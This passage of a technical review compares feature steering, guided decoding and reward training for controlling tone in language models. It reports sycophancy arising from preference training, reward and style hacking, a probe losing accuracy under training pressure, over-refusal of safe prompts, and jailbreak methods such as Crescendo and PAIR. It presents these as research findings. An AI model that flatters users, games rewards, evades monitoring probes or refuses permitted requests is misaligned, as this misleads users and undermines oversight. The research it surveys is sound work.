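| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.4 | 6.6 GB |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.8 | 9.4 GB |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.9 | 137.9 GB |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.4 | 1.5 GB |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 0.2 | 9.2 GB |

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised methods consistently outperform general-purpose models. On sentiment, the attribute here closest to tone, GeDi beat prompting by only half a percentage point, and its score ranged from 81.0% to 97.6% depending on the classifier used to measure it. GeDi used a far smaller model than the prompted Llama 2, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and current chat models follow instructions much better.

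The DExperts result is hard to believe. It scored 50.5% on one of these datasets, compared with the 95.4% originally reported, and a system that ignored the requested sentiment would do as well. Multi CTG, another system in the study, also scored at chance, with 50.1% for two sentiments and 24.9% for four topics. Both results look more like set-up problems than real failures. The study ran each system's published code as a black box, which would make such problems easy to miss.

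### A word list that beats the classifiers

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), the other recent study, covers politeness, which is clearly a matter of tone. It also introduces SWAI, a method that needs no extra model. SWAI counts how often each token appears in, for example, polite requests compared with other requests, and turns the counts into a score for each token. Tokens that are rare in both sets get scores near zero, so a few chance appearances don't matter much. At each step of generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies each favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 4.5.

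These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each task has three classes, so guessing would score about 33%:

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Perplexity, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37% | 57% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39% | 22% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35% | 69% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 85% | 77% | 25.9 |

Here, too, accuracy depended on strength. For reading level, it was 65% with a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 1.5 and fell at higher values. The word scores were clearly responsible for the control, because when An and colleagues aimed for elementary English but used the scores for another level, accuracy dropped from 92% to under 10%.

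The comparison with the other methods is weaker. Both Llama models were base models, which puts prompting at a disadvantage. For reading level, the DExperts figures are what would result if the judge had rated every text at the same level, so that baseline probably wasn't working. The accuracies on these two tasks are all consistent with samples of 77 texts for GeDi and DExperts and 97 for prompting, so the methods were probably tested on small and different samples.

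Even so, the SWAI result shows that a fixed bonus for certain words can make text much more polite, although the scores ignore context. Feature steering would do much the same if it were applied after the last layer. In the worked example with "wonderful" and "adequate", each unit of push along the "warm" direction added 0.7 to the logit of "wonderful", whatever the text was about. A word list is much less promising for stance, because "keep the street open" and "don't keep the street open" express opposite stances in nearly the same words.

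### Using a classifier's gradient on sparse features

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas's *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) and their follow-up, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), return to PPLM's idea of following a gradient and combine it with SAEs. Both methods work on attention queries. A query is a list of numbers that an attention head computes for a token and uses to select which earlier tokens to read from. Changing the query affects what the head reads without adding anything directly to the residual stream.

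They train a small SAE for each attention head in a middle layer. Steering then works like this:

1. Run labelled examples of each class through the model and average their feature strengths. The average for class k is its prototype, cₖ.
2. Let the model write a reply without steering, and encode the queries as feature strengths z.
3. Measure the squared distance dₖ from z to each prototype, and turn the distances into probabilities:

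   P(target | z) = exp(−d of target) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ)

4. Move z a small step in the direction that raises log P(target | z), and repeat until the gradient is close to zero.
5. Decode z back into queries and let the model continue from there.

Step 3 is a classifier, so this is classifier guidance applied to features instead of words. Working out the gradient in step 4 shows how close it is to ordinary steering. The terms in z cancel, which leaves

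∇ log P(target | z) = 2 · (c of target − Σₖ Pₖ cₖ)

With two classes, this becomes 2 · (1 − P(target)) · (c of target − c of other). The push always points along the difference between the two class averages, like a difference-in-means vector computed from features, and the text affects only its size. The push is large when the reply is far from the target and shrinks almost to zero as the reply gets close. With more classes, the direction can also change with the text.

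The 2026 paper first tested the method on finding paths through a grid, which has nothing to do with tone but is easy to score exactly. A reply succeeds if the path is valid and is also as short, as safe or as long as required. These are the success rates for Qwen3 4B, where CAA is the dense baseline from the SAE-SSV study:

| Method | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
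| CAA | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| SAE-SSV, adapted to queries | 54.8% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| Gradient without an SAE | 54.0% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Gradient with an SAE | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

The sparse version did best, but it beat the same method without an SAE by at most 1.5 points. Most of the improvement on safe paths therefore doesn't depend on the gradient or the SAE, and may come from steering queries.

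The second test is closer to tone control. The model gives feedback on a student's C++ code, and the feedback should match one of the six levels in Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from "remember" to "create". With GPT-4o as the judge, feedback steered by the sparse method matched the intended level 25.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.2% for CAA and 21.1% for the gradient without an SAE. Guessing would score about 17%. On a score with the same three parts as the one in *AxBench*, the sparse method was best for five of the six levels, often by small margins (0.950 against 0.907 for "understand").

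The classifier may be part of the problem. In the 2025 paper, a similar set-up with 300 examples per level assigned only 38% of texts to the right level. Following the gradient of such a classifier won't reliably lead to the intended level. Both papers also fine-tuned the model on the task before steering it, so the method takes more preparation than picking a feature from a public collection.

The 2026 paper's clearest success is on TruthfulQA. The gradient method raised Qwen's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.67 to 0.74, while CAA raised it to 0.69 and changed the next-token probabilities far more. But that test used the version of the gradient method without an SAE. Neither paper compares its method with GeDi, FUDGE or DExperts.

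### How the two approaches differ in practice

| | Feature steering | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | an SAE with a feature that affects the attribute | usually labelled texts, or a ready-made classifier |
| Reaction to the text so far | usually the same push at every token | new scores at every token |
| Extra work per token | one vector addition | classifier scores, or one or two more language models |
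| Access to the model | activations at one layer | next-token probabilities (activations and gradients for PPLM) |
| Open to inspection | the feature's label and the texts that activate it | how far each candidate word moved |

For feature steering, a developer can choose a feature by its label, but still needs examples to check that the feature changes the output. Guided decoding usually needs examples from the start, though not always many. Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did, using experts trained on a dataset with only around 650 toxic comments. If the SAE has no feature for a tone, a few hundred examples may be enough for guided decoding instead.

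**Reaction to the text.** Classifier guidance can weaken once the text has the right tone, while an ordinary feature push continues at full strength. Suppose the hotel review is already warm, so the classifier scores "fine", "delightful" and "dull" at 0.95, 0.99 and 0.90. At α = 1, their probabilities barely change, from 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.61, 0.11 and 0.29. Not every guided method weakens this way. DExperts compares the probabilities two models give the next word, so it keeps pushing even when the text is already warm enough.

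Guidance can struggle when the model strongly favours the opposite tone or stance, which is often the case with stance. When GPT-2's unguided continuations were evenly split between positive and negative, DExperts made 94% of them positive. When every unguided continuation was negative, it made only 36% positive. Guidance can only reweight the model's candidate words, and few of them may lead to the opposite tone or stance. Feature steering acts before the model produces those candidates, so it might do better here. SAE-SSV turned 63% of negative reviews positive with Llama 3.1 8B, but the model, prompts and judge were all different, so comparing the two figures can't show which method works better.

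Liu and colleagues used DExperts on GPT-3 through an interface that showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 52% to 11%. Feature steering would have been impossible because outsiders couldn't access the model's activations. Neither method works through an interface that returns only finished text, which leaves prompting as the remaining option.

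With guided decoding, a developer can see which words became more likely, but not always why the classifier preferred them. Liu and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups, and guidance would carry that error into the generated text. An SAE feature has a readable description, but the description may be wrong about the feature's effect. SWAI's word list is the easiest to check and correct, since anyone can read it and delete an entry.

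## How does feature steering compare with training on rewards?

Reward-based training seems to hold a tone more firmly than steering and to keep the text more coherent. But it takes more data, and it can shift a model's stance when developers wanted only a better tone. No published study seems to compare SAE steering directly with reward training on tone. The LoRA scores in *AxBench* came from fine-tuning on example replies, without a reward, so the nearest evidence is a comparison of reward training with steering that appears to use dense vectors. Developers can also combine the two methods, either by using a reward to choose which features to steer or by computing the reward from a model's internal activity.

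### How a reward changes a model

Reward-based training usually starts with preference data. People or LLM judges see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, to predict those choices. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the standard loss as

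loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model gives a 73% probability that people will prefer it.

The reward model then scores the chat model's own replies. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the chat model writes several replies to each prompt. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

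With no limit on this process, the model would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing the reply y, π(y) is the trained model's, and KL is the divergence between the two. The best possible π has a simple form:

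π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all replies. Rearranging the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

Suppose the original model gives a warm reply 20% of the time, the reward is 1 for warm replies and 0 for others, and β is 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) is 7.39, so the warm replies have a weight of 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 against 0.8 for the others. The chance of a warm reply rises to 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%. It would rise to only 29% with β at 2, and to almost 100% with β at 0.1.

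The α in classifier-guided decoding corresponds to 1/β in reward training. But guidance adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes, while training changes the model's weights to give whole replies new probabilities.

The formula also shows how a reward for tone can change stance. Suppose the original model agrees with the user half the time, whatever its tone, and the judges give an extra half point to replies that agree:

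| Reply | Original chance | Reward | Chance after training (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, agrees | 10% | 1.5 | 47% |
| Warm, disagrees | 10% | 1.0 | 17% |
| Curt, agrees | 40% | 0.5 | 26% |
| Curt, disagrees | 40% | 0 | 9% |

Warm replies still rise to 65%, as the developer wanted, but agreement also rises from 50% to 73%, which nobody asked for, because of a small preference in the scores.

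Real training only approximates this optimum, and it can fail. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO to make a model less sycophantic. In its first version, the reward rose for a while before training collapsed. The model moved steadily further from the original, and its replies became extremely short. Adding a minimum reply length made training stable and kept the model's divergence from the original close to zero.

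### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the formula for π* around. If a model is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + c

where c is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Putting this into the reward model's loss makes c cancel:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

Developers can therefore train the chat model directly on pairs of preferred replies (y⁺) and rejected ones (y⁻).

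SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the original model as well. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, use this version:

loss = −log σ(β · ℓ(y⁺) − β · ℓ(y⁻) − γ)

ℓ(y) is the average log-probability per token, so longer replies don't lose out merely for being long, and γ is the margin by which the preferred reply should win.

A low SimPO loss doesn't guarantee good text. Suppose ℓ is −1.0 for the preferred reply and −1.2 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −3.0 and −4.0. The gap grows from 0.2 to 1.0, so the loss falls, even though both replies become much less likely. The loss has no term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so developers rely on a low learning rate for that.

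### Training a character

AI companies use "character training" to give an assistant a lasting personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version in November 2025. It has three steps:

1. Write a constitution, a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. Have a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answer a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. Have the model in training answer the same prompts without it. Then run DPO with the larger model's replies as the preferred ones.
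3. Have the trained model write 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, and fine-tune it on those.

The larger model's reply always counts as better, so no person or reward model needs to compare the replies. Maiya and colleagues also add a divergence penalty and a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred replies, which guards against the problem with low losses described above.

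They trained LoRA adapters for eleven personas on each of three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, misaligned and "flourishing", a candid assistant that puts humanity's wellbeing first. Many of these mainly change the model's tone. For example, when asked where to buy steroids, the nonchalant, poetic and sarcastic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. The sycophantic persona also changes the model's stance, since it always agrees with the user.

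To test how robust each method was, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply. Models given system prompts often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering preserved the persona much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training gave the best average results across the models.

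The third step made the persona last longer. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.95 for Llama after all three steps and 0.79 after DPO alone. Without the third step, models more often copied the plain tone of the first reply.

An LLM judge also compared the replies for coherence. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model:

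| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| DPO alone | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The steered replies were sometimes wildly exaggerated. When a user suggested that vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered toward sarcasm produced long strings of capitals and hyphenated words. Maiya and colleagues found the steering strength hard to tune, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap.

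The judge is a more serious problem, because GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the preferred replies for DPO. It may have given the trained models higher scores for matching its own style. Their large margins over steering probably reflect a real difference, given replies like the one about vaccines, but their narrow win over prompting on Gemma is much weaker evidence of one.

Training also had some side effects. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability except with the misaligned persona, whose constitution asks for misleading advice. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and 47.9% with the flourishing one. Both drops are several times the standard error, and a lower score is a poor result for a persona meant to tell hard truths.

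Their personality test is useful for checking such changes. They offered each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge infer the choice from its reply. About 25,000 replies per test let them rank roughly 150 traits. The loving and flourishing personas both suppressed arrogance, but the flourishing one moved the model less towards sycophancy. A developer could use this test to see whether a warmer constitution also makes a model more agreeable.

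### When rewards favour agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

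OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off but were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The full rollback took about a day.

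In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people only weakly prefer to hear that they are right, although such a preference would be a natural explanation. They graded how far replies in three public preference datasets validated what the user had said. The preference was strongest in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the two shares were almost equal.

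The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was reasonable, as when the user's claim was true. But in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, the gap in favour of agreement was 23 percentage points even on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to thumbs-up ratings.

The instructions given to an LLM judge can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using grading rules that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement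 and sometimes reduced it. So rewarding empathy can increase agreement, but this experiment doesn't show that it usually does.

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the training data contains no sycophantic examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this effect in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. The model gave in to users more than twice as often after DPO as before it. Most of the increase came from pairs in which a strong model had written the preferred reply and a weak model the rejected one.

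Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, looked for the cause in the data. An LLM judge labelled under 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones. However, the strong model was more than ten times as sycophantic as the weak one. DPO probably taught OLMo the overall difference between the two models, including a tendency that hardly shows in any single reply.

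*Open Character Training* also pairs replies from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with replies from a smaller one. Its personas could therefore pick up other habits from the larger model, including how readily it agrees with users. A developer might not notice this by reading the training pairs, so they would have to test the finished model's stance.

### Letting a reward choose the features

Feature steering normally requires someone to pick a feature and a strength. Ferrao and colleagues let preference training do both. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), leaves the language model and its SAE unchanged and trains a small adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter computes

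u = Wx + b

vᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(0, |uᵢ| − τᵢ)

x′ = x + W_dec v

A positive vᵢ turns feature i up, and a negative one turns it down. If uᵢ falls between −τᵢ and τᵢ, the adapter does not change the feature. Training sets W, b and the thresholds τᵢ by minimising the SimPO loss plus a penalty that keeps most entries of v at zero. Unlike ordinary steering, the adapter can change which features it adjusts, and by how much, at every token.

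Ferrao and colleagues trained adapters for the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated replies. The adapters changed an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger. The study doesn't give results for full SimPO training on AlpacaEval, which measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model.

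| Model | SimPO loss | TruthfulQA | Maths (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 6.99 | 55.8% | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| 2B, full SimPO training | 2.19 | 61.4% | 4.4% | – |
| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 56.1% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 2B, FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 60.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 9B, original | 6.09 | 61.0% | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| 9B, full SimPO training | 2.74 | 59.4% | 77.8% | – |
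| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 62.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 9B, FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 62.8% | 18.6% | 5.6% |

FSRL produced nearly useless text, although it did well on training loss and beat full training on that measure with the larger model. The larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and it no longer got any maths problems right. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, with no divergence penalty, the adapter pushed some features to extreme values. They present FSRL as a way to study preference training, not as a competitor to it.

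The main finding is that the adapter raised the share of active features related to style, such as formatting and punctuation, and cut the share related to alignment, such as honesty, safety and ethics. An LLM sorted the features into these groups by their descriptions. In the larger model, the style share rose by 256% and the alignment share fell by 54%. The smaller model showed the same pattern, and one of its most strongly amplified features was for dashes.

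Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's style changes and alignment changes separately to find out which mattered. In the smaller model, removing the style changes raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing the alignment changes raised it to only 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. They call this "style-hacking" because the adapter fits the preference data by changing the presentation more than the content.

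That conclusion is fairly safe for the smaller model but less safe for the larger one. The last row of the table shows that a new adapter, trained without access to style features, still reached a loss of 2.62, lower than with full SimPO training. So the style features were convenient but not necessary. It's also uncertain whether full training relies on the same features, because the fully trained 9B model could still do maths and the FSRL version couldn't. "Style" here covers punctuation and lists more than warmth or formality, so the result doesn't show that preference data favours a particular tone.

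Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL), from Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, gives the choice a simpler form. A small network reads the activation at one layer and picks a single feature to turn up for the next token. It learns from a task reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and uses a fixed strength. During longer replies, it can pick only from a starting set and features that have already been active. These are the main results for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B:

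| Task | Before | With CRL |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.1% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ) | 60.2% | 65.9% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 41.5% | 49.1% |
| Answering safe requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | 86.4% | 87.6% |

The gains were under half a point on three other question sets. None of the tasks is about tone, and refusal is the closest to stance.

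Most of the MMLU gain came from fixing the format of the answers. When Cho and colleagues restricted the original model to the letters A to D, it scored 55.2%, and CRL scored 55.6% in the same test. Formatting might also explain why the original 2B model in the FSRL study scored only 30% on MMLU, close to guessing. The FSRL adapter raised that score to 42%, but it may only have taught the model to answer in the expected format.

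On HarmBench, the classifier that supplied the reward also scored the final replies, so the network could have learned to satisfy that classifier. Turning up whichever feature was already most active gave 48.0%, nearly as good as the trained network's choices. That rule didn't help at all on the ambiguous BBQ questions, so the gain there is better evidence than the HarmBench gain that CRL learned something useful.

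CRL also logs the feature it picks at every token, which is its main purpose. Steering at several layers raised the HarmBench score to 87.1%, but made it harder to tell which feature caused which effect. The learned choices are also task-specific. The network trained on MMLU lowered maths accuracy by 10 points compared with no steering.

### Using features as the reward

Features can also help decide which replies deserve a reward. The most direct example is the reward model of Zhang, Shi and colleagues, called SARM. It encodes the activation at the last token of a reply with an SAE and computes

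reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is a learned weight. After training on about 80,000 preference pairs, SARM gave a positive weight to a feature for ethical considerations and a negative one to a feature for derogatory language. A developer who found a positive weight on flattery could lower it before training a chat model.

This openness didn't lower the scores. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. The score fell to 68.4 when the encoder started from random weights instead of the SAE's. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, rewards for safe replies to safety questions rose and other rewards stayed about the same. These experiments score existing replies, so they don't show how a chat model would behave after training on an edited reward.

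*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to divide credit among the tokens in a reply. GRPO gives every token the same credit, even though only some of them made the answer right or wrong. SAEPO compares each token's features with those in correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and gives extra credit to tokens that look more like the correct answers. This raised average scores on maths and coding tests, and the finished model runs without the SAE. The same method might suit tone, because a few words often make a reply sound cold, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

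Other work derives the reward from the model's activations without an SAE. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read activations) to predict how a stronger model would grade Gemma 3 12B's corrections of its own false claims, then used those predictions in the reward. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model's ordinary answers. The rest depended on other probes that flagged doubtful claims as the model wrote, so that it could correct them.

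The main attraction of probes is their low price. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 if the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had searched the web to check each claim. The saving would probably be much smaller for tone, because judging tone needs no web search. Prasad and colleagues name sycophancy as a target for future work.

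Fel and colleagues studied that problem in OLMo 3. Filtering out suspicious training pairs barely reduced sycophancy. Penalising individual replies with an internal sycophancy score did no better than training less, which also gave up some of the benefits of DPO. Both methods depend on sycophancy being visible in individual replies, and in this case it mostly wasn't visible there.

Their solution was to penalise the model for relying on sycophancy when it learned to prefer one reply over another. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the preferred reply, and d a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy. They add this to the DPO loss:

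λ · ((x · d) · (d · ∇m))²

The first factor measures how strongly the activation points along d, and the second measures how much m would change if the activation moved in that direction. If either factor is zero, there is no penalty. The model can still learn to prefer better replies, as long as it doesn't do so through d.

With this penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept nearly all the benefits of DPO, while its sycophancy stayed about the same as before. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The sycophancy test measured whether the model changed its answer to a factual question after the user said the answer was wrong, so the penalty affected the model's stance and not just its tone. An SAE feature could supply d, though the sycophancy experiments didn't test one.

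### Permanence, cost and inspection

| | Feature steering | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change is | in the activations, while the software runs | in the weights |
| Undoing it | set the strength to zero | restore the old weights or remove the LoRA adapter |
| Making it stronger or weaker | change one number | usually train again |
| Data | examples to choose and test a feature | preference pairs, or prompts and a way to score replies |
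| Computing | an SAE, a search for the strength, and a small cost per token | a training run, then no extra cost per token |
| Open to inspection | the feature, its label and its strength | the data and the reward, but not all that the model learned from them |

The lasting effect of reward training helps when users try to talk a model out of its character, as the role-play test showed, but it also makes mistakes harder to undo. OpenAI could soften GPT-4o's behaviour with a new system prompt on Sunday night, but it had to replace the model to remove the cause. A developer who had made an assistant too agreeable by steering could turn the feature down at once. LoRA gives reward training some of the same flexibility because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

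**Data.** The number of examples can be a misleading measure of human work. Character training used 12,000 transcripts in its last step alone, but models wrote all of them. The human work was mainly writing a constitution of about ten statements for each persona, plus some prompts. The few hundred sentence pairs used to choose a feature may take as much care to write. For an unusual tone, a constitution may be easier to write than the pairs, and it doesn't depend on the SAE having the right feature.

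The computing needed for feature steering depends mostly on whether someone has already published an SAE for the model. With a published SAE, CRL took 0.5 to 5.5 hours to train on one A100 GPU for each task and layer, and it slowed the model by 8–9%. Steering with a fixed feature needs no such training. Reward training needs a new run for each tone or stance, and scoring the replies can take more computing than updating the weights.

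A developer can identify exactly which feature is used to steer a model, though the feature's label may not describe its effect correctly. After reward training, a developer may be unable to explain a change in the model's behavior even with the complete dataset, as happened with OLMo 3. Methods such as FSRL and SARM make reward training easier to inspect by expressing part of what is learned as a list of features.

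Training can also make such tools less reliable. Fel and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping a probe's score for harmful content low. When training could change the activations that the probe read, the probe's AUROC for telling harmful answers from safe ones (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. It stayed at 0.84 or above when the probe's output counted only as a reward for the text. In both cases, a newly trained probe could still find the information. Anyone who uses a feature both to train a model and to check it should therefore test the feature again after training.

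## What does feature steering cost in quality, side effects and computing?

Feature steering adds almost no time to text generation. Its main drawbacks are the setup work it requires from developers and the damage it does to the model's other abilities, which can be severe when the steering is strong. Most of the measurements involve refusals and exam-style questions, so they are only a rough guide to the drawbacks of steering tone.

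### Stronger refusals, weaker answers

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE at Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens, and these became the candidates. The researchers clamped candidates' activations to 12, checked the replies to 250 other prompts, and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

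The first two columns below come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised requests. The other three come from tests of knowledge, truthfulness and maths, which are unrelated to refusal.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt about safety | 70% | 18% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
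| Feature clamped to 10 | 91% | 41% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96% | 68% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Some extra refusals of safe prompts were expected, but the fall in benchmark scores in the last three columns was surprising. Refusals can't explain it, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain it, because they added the error back. Scores fell in every broad subject area of MMLU, including harmless ones, and the model picked answer C far more often than any other letter.

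The system prompt helped much less than steering on WildGuard but left the model's abilities intact. It also did slightly better than steering against Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. The attack succeeded 56% of the time against the plain model, 33% with the feature clamped to 12, and 29% with the system prompt. However, the system prompt led to more needless refusals than steering on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words (such as asking how to "kill" a computer process).

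### Are refusal features entangled with general abilities?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more deeply entangled with general abilities than people had thought, but they don't propose a mechanism. Accuracy also fell, in some cases further, when they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, which is evidence against the idea that refusal is special. One steered reply credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

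Excessively strong steering could explain much of the loss. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features to only 4. An attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the request then succeeded 13% of the time, down from 54%. MMLU fell by just three points, and the maths score rose slightly. Weak steering did little against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Clamping the main feature to 4 lowered PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 87%, and getting it down to 10% took a value of 12. The loss in quality therefore depends on how much the model has to change. A slightly warmer tone might need only weak steering, but these experiments didn't test tone.

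Like Phi-3, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B performed worse on benchmarks when steered. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised its refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80%, but lowered its MMLU score from 68% to 59% and its maths score from 79% to 61%.

Choosing features differently can change which abilities steering harms. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared the same harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak. They tested which features consistently changed in strength on the request's own words, then steered tens to hundreds of those features. This made four chat models safer, with little or no loss on MMLU for at least three. But the models got worse at following instructions, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. That would matter for tone steering too, because a friendlier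 reply is less useful if the user asked for three short suggestions and got one long one.

Assogba and colleagues think earlier studies did badly because they steered only a handful of features and trusted the features' labels. Steering too few features might explain the results of O'Brien and colleagues, but trusting labels doesn't, because they chose their feature by its effect on refusals.

### Automatic steering and coherence

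In January 2025, one researcher ran a small test more closely related to tone, comparing Goodfire's Auto Steer tool with plain prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Given a short description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds SAE features that separate them, and optimises each feature's strength.

The test covered ten behaviours, including being professional, creative and technical. Each had 30 prompts, some that suited the behaviour and some that made it difficult. GPT-4o mini rated every reply from 1 to 5 for coherence, and rated the behaviour on a separate scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change.

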